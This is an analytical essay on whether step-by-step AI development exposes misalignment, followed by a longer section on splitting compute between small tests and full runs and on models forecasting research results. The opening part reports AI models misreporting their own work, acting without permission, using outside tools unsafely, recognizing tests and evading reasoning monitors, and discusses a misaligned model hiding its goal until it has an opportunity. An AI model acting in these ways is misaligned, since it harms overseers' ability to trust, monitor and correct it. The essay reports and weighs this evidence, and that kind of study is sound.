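People who trust iterative design expect new failures to appear first in mild forms and to resemble earlier ones. They also expect repairs to keep working in later models and different checks to catch different faults. If they are right, developers should get better at predicting how the next model will behave before they train it.

Those who doubt it expect developers to remove the failures they test for while other kinds continue to appear. They also expect models to recognize tests more often and several checks to miss the same fault. But they don't have to expect obvious misbehaviour, since a patient misaligned system would behave well until it had a real opportunity to misbehave. Both sides would predict a long record of good behaviour, so such a record can't settle the disagreement.

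Experiments on detection could be more informative. One team can train a model to have a hidden goal, and another can try to find the goal without being told what it is. Anthropic cites a first trial in which several methods revealed important facts about a model that ordinary tests of behaviour did not, though under relatively favourable conditions. If the searching teams kept succeeding as models became more capable, the doubters would have less reason to think that a misaligned system could stay hidden. A model's good behaviour would be weaker evidence of alignment if those teams began to fail more often.

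### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. By the end of the month, it had dropped the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor because it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

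The decision supports learning step by step. OpenAI found the problem in tests before release and acted on it, even though that meant a delay. The company also hopes to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model, which is the product of the first and largest stage of training, so it may be able to fix the problem without starting again.

It also shows that a small step can make alignment worse. OpenAI's safeguards during training did not prevent the regression, and the company found it only once the model existed. Finding it then would be too late if a model could cause irreversible harm during training. GPT-6.1 Astra was also an easy case in one respect, because its faults showed up in tests. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test might have passed.

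OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes its results, which give each side some support. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so the regression did not continue unchecked. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognizing tests, and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

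According to thezvi, similar scores suggest that developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI could check for this effect by comparing how often a model misbehaves in tests and in ordinary internal work, which looks less like a test. If the model misbehaved more often in internal work on comparable tasks, its test scores would be overstating its alignment.

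## How should limited compute be divided between small tests and large runs?

Most new methods are safe to try at full size, but researchers have long lists of ideas and no developer has enough compute to try them all. Sholto Douglas, who was then working on Google's Gemini models, said in a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the hard part is choosing which to pursue "under very imperfect information". He described a cycle in which researchers try an idea, repeat the trial at several sizes and work out what went wrong, the last of which takes more of their time than most people would expect.

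Small tests give imperfect information because nobody knows whether a trend will continue. Douglas said that some changes that help small models hurt large ones, so researchers have to guess from trend lines and intuition which changes will matter. Large runs therefore test methods as well as produce models. A team that does only small-scale research can keep making its methods more efficient while moving away from those that work at larger scales. Douglas thought teams had to keep doing large runs to learn which of their improvements "fall off the curve".

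He guessed that the Gemini programme would go perhaps five times as fast with ten times the compute. If speed follows a power law, doubling the compute would make the programme about 1.6 times as fast.

### What development costs

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' R&D spending on compute went to the final runs that produced released models. The OpenAI figures are for 2024, and the others cover twelve months ending in 2025.

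| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Besides testing ideas, the rest of the money paid for artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The estimates are also rough. About 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs comes from a single model, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the money, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

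Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax's higher share of compute spent on large runs fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share does not.

The ideas behind leading AI models often took little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in the main stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of these innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s, a common AI chip. All the training runs in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. By Barnett's figures, training a leading model in 2025 took at least 10²⁵, which is at least 250,000 times as many.

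Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute. Many of these perform the same calculation more efficiently, so the result is mathematically guaranteed and researchers only have to measure the speed. Testing them may still require many chips at once. The experiments for ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among many chips, used hardware about as powerful as 50 H100s. For the innovations that did need training runs, compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year.

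Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. This leaves out failed ideas, unpublished trials and later tests of whether the innovation still helped in larger models. A good idea can therefore take little compute to develop even though finding out which ideas are good takes a lot.

### What a cheap test saves

Suppose a full-size run uses 100 units of compute, a small test uses 1, and one idea in ten works at full scale. Without small tests, a developer needs ten full runs on average to find an idea that works, for a total of 1,000 units.

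Now suppose the developer first tests 1,000 ideas, and 95% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones pass. The tests use 1,000 units of compute. Full runs of the 95 good ideas and 450 bad ones that pass use another 54,500, so each success takes 55,500/95, or about 584 units. If only 5% of the bad ideas pass, the developer does 140 full runs, and each success takes about 158 units.

A developer who can't make the small test stricter can add a middle-sized test. Suppose it takes 10 units of compute per idea and passes 95% of the good ideas that reach it and 10% of the bad ones. Testing the 545 ideas that passed the lenient small test takes 5,450 units and leaves about 90 good ideas and 45 bad ones. Using both tests takes less compute overall than using either alone, though the middle-sized test alone would still take less than the lenient small test alone.

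| Screening | Good ideas found among 1,000 | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| Small test that passes 50% of bad ideas | 95 | 584 |
| Middle-sized test alone | 95 | 300 |
| Lenient small test, then middle-sized test | 90 | 221 |
| Small test that passes 5% of bad ideas | 95 | 158 |

With the strict small test, testing takes only 1,000 of the 15,000 units, or 7%. Real developers seem to spend their money in nearly the opposite proportions, probably in part because they don't give each idea its own full run. Barnett's list, for example, includes 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3 alone.

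Combining many ideas in one run uses less compute per idea, but a single bad idea can spoil the run, and the developer may not know which one did it. An idea that passes the strict test has a 68% chance of being good, so the chance that 17 such ideas are all good is about 0.1%. If the test passed only 1% of bad ideas, each idea that passed would have a 91% chance of being good, and the chance that all 17 were good would rise to about 21%. A developer who combines ideas therefore has good reason to use much more compute to test each one first.

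### Good ideas that fail the test

These calculations assume that nearly every good idea passes, but some methods overtake their rivals only at scale. Suppose 40 of the 100 good ideas are like this, and the strict test passes only 5% of them, the same rate as for bad ideas. It then passes 57 of the other 60 good ideas but only 2 of these 40, along with 45 bad ideas.

Each success now takes about 193 units of compute, compared with 158 before. The test has rejected 41 of the 100 good ideas, but the developer might not notice anything wrong because compute per success has risen by only 22%.

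The ideas that fail small tests may also be among the most valuable. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at the small end of the compute range, and extrapolated that they were about 77 times as efficient at the compute levels of 2017. Later refinements to the transformer hardly changed how its loss fell with compute, so a small test would measure their benefit fairly accurately. But an idea that started out behind would fail a small test, even if its relative efficiency grew with compute as quickly as the transformer's.

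Giving all 896 rejected ideas a full run would take about 2,200 units of compute for each good one recovered. Testing a random 45 of them at the middle size would take less compute: 450 units, or about 4% of what the developer has already used. The sample would contain two good ideas on average. If their benefit shows at that size, the developer learns roughly how many good ideas the small test rejects. The developer could also keep any idea whose disadvantage shrinks between two small sizes, although small differences in how quickly ideas improve with size are hard to measure.

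The companies best able to look for such ideas may be reluctant to try them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that a failed idea wastes more resources when training runs are larger, so leading companies may keep to proven methods. Companies with less compute have more reason to try unusual ideas that could save a lot of it, but they may not have enough to check whether those ideas scale.

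### Predicting the result without a run

Screening methods by predicting their results, without running them, would use the least compute. People already make such predictions whenever they decide what to test. A METR risk assessment cited in *rTaste* (2026) found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could predict which of two research ideas would work better. They collected pairs of ideas that had been compared in the same conference paper, described each idea without its results, and asked the model which had scored better on more benchmarks (standard tests). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it summaries of related papers. It then chose correctly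 in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about 52% without the fine-tuning. An answer counted only if the model chose the same idea when the two appeared in the opposite order.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 of the harder pairs, with five people voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the fine-tuned system on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best-performing researcher on each topic raises the researchers' total to 27, but this overstates their accuracy because their results on these same pairs determined who counted as best. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction, probably less than someone would spend deciding how to use a month of computing time.

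A model can appear to predict a result it has already read. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues included in every test pair an idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and they let the system retrieve only earlier papers. They also tried 33 comparisons involving new, unpublished ideas. The system got 21 right (63.6%), but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. All these ideas were prompting methods, which people can test without a large training run.

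The system may use superficial clues to some extent, but it doesn't depend on them. Its accuracy did not depend much on which idea was newer, and adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not mislead it. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest other clues and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when a clue favoured the winning idea and 69% when it did not.

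Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar accuracy from a much smaller model. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on most of a set of 11,488 pairs from public rankings of language-processing methods. It chose correctly in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without fine-tuning. A pair counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would get 25%.

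No idea appeared in both the training and the test pairs, but both sets covered the same years. The model could therefore learn from methods published after the ones it was judging, which a real forecaster can't do. On recent methods from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, the fine-tuned versions of the model scored between 29% and 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. The best version scored 67.5% on the pairs Wen and colleagues collected.

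### Predicting how large the effect will be

Choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show how much better it is. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether models could predict scores. They had language models propose and make 288 changes to programs for eight past machine-learning contests. Five models then used a description and the altered code to predict the score after each change.

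The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in the results. Under a simple statistical model, its top-ranked idea would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. But Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so the direction was probably easier to guess than when every idea is meant to help. Accuracy also varied between contests. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 94% of the variation in the contest on detecting toxic comments, but only 39% in the one on identifying dog breeds.

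All five models underestimated large changes. When a score changed by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2, because the largest improvements depend partly on details that the model could not foresee. But the ideas with the highest predictions still tend to improve scores by less than predicted. The figures that Bansal and colleagues report imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so a developer shouldn't expect more than the model predicts.

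*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose a series of experiments. Each model had 40 hours on one H100 chip, and another AI system wrote the code. Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human expert on each task, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.4. The strongest experts, however, were better at judging whether a result was more than random variation. They first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment.

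Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same series. They compared the models with a simple guess that the score would stay the same. The best models closed about half of the gap between the error of that guess and the smallest error that random variation allows.

Even a modest predictor could save compute. Suppose it correctly classifies 64% of good ideas and 64% of bad ones, and its mistakes are independent of the lenient small test's. If the developer tests only the ideas predicted to be good, each success takes about 373 units of compute instead of 584. But the developer would discard 36 of the 100 good ideas untested. It would lose fewer by using the predictions to decide which ideas to test first.

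### Methods that nobody has scaled

These studies provide little evidence about new kinds of methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' solutions, and it found none with a component missing from the existing literature. The same was true of the human experts' solutions. The studies also did not test whether a model could use small-scale results to predict what would happen with thousands of times more compute.

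A predictor trained on published results also has gaps in its training data, because researchers who abandon a method after a small test leave no record of how it would have done at full size. Published advice can be wrong, too. A predictor trained on everything published by 2021 would have learned from Kaplan's advice on model size but not from Hoffmann's correction.

A predictor could still reason about how a new method works. It might find that one step would become impractical on larger problems, as Lighthill did with Winograd's program, and people could check that argument. Current predictors' explanations are less dependable. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy was only 48%. One version of Mule and colleagues' model learned to justify some choices by calling an idea "more recent", though the descriptions contained no dates.

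Researchers could test a predictor by training it only on papers published before a certain date, showing it small-scale results for pairs of methods that people later compared at full scale, and asking it which rankings reversed. This would require full-scale results for methods that did badly in small tests. Researchers could start collecting these by trying a random sample of rejected ideas at larger sizes.
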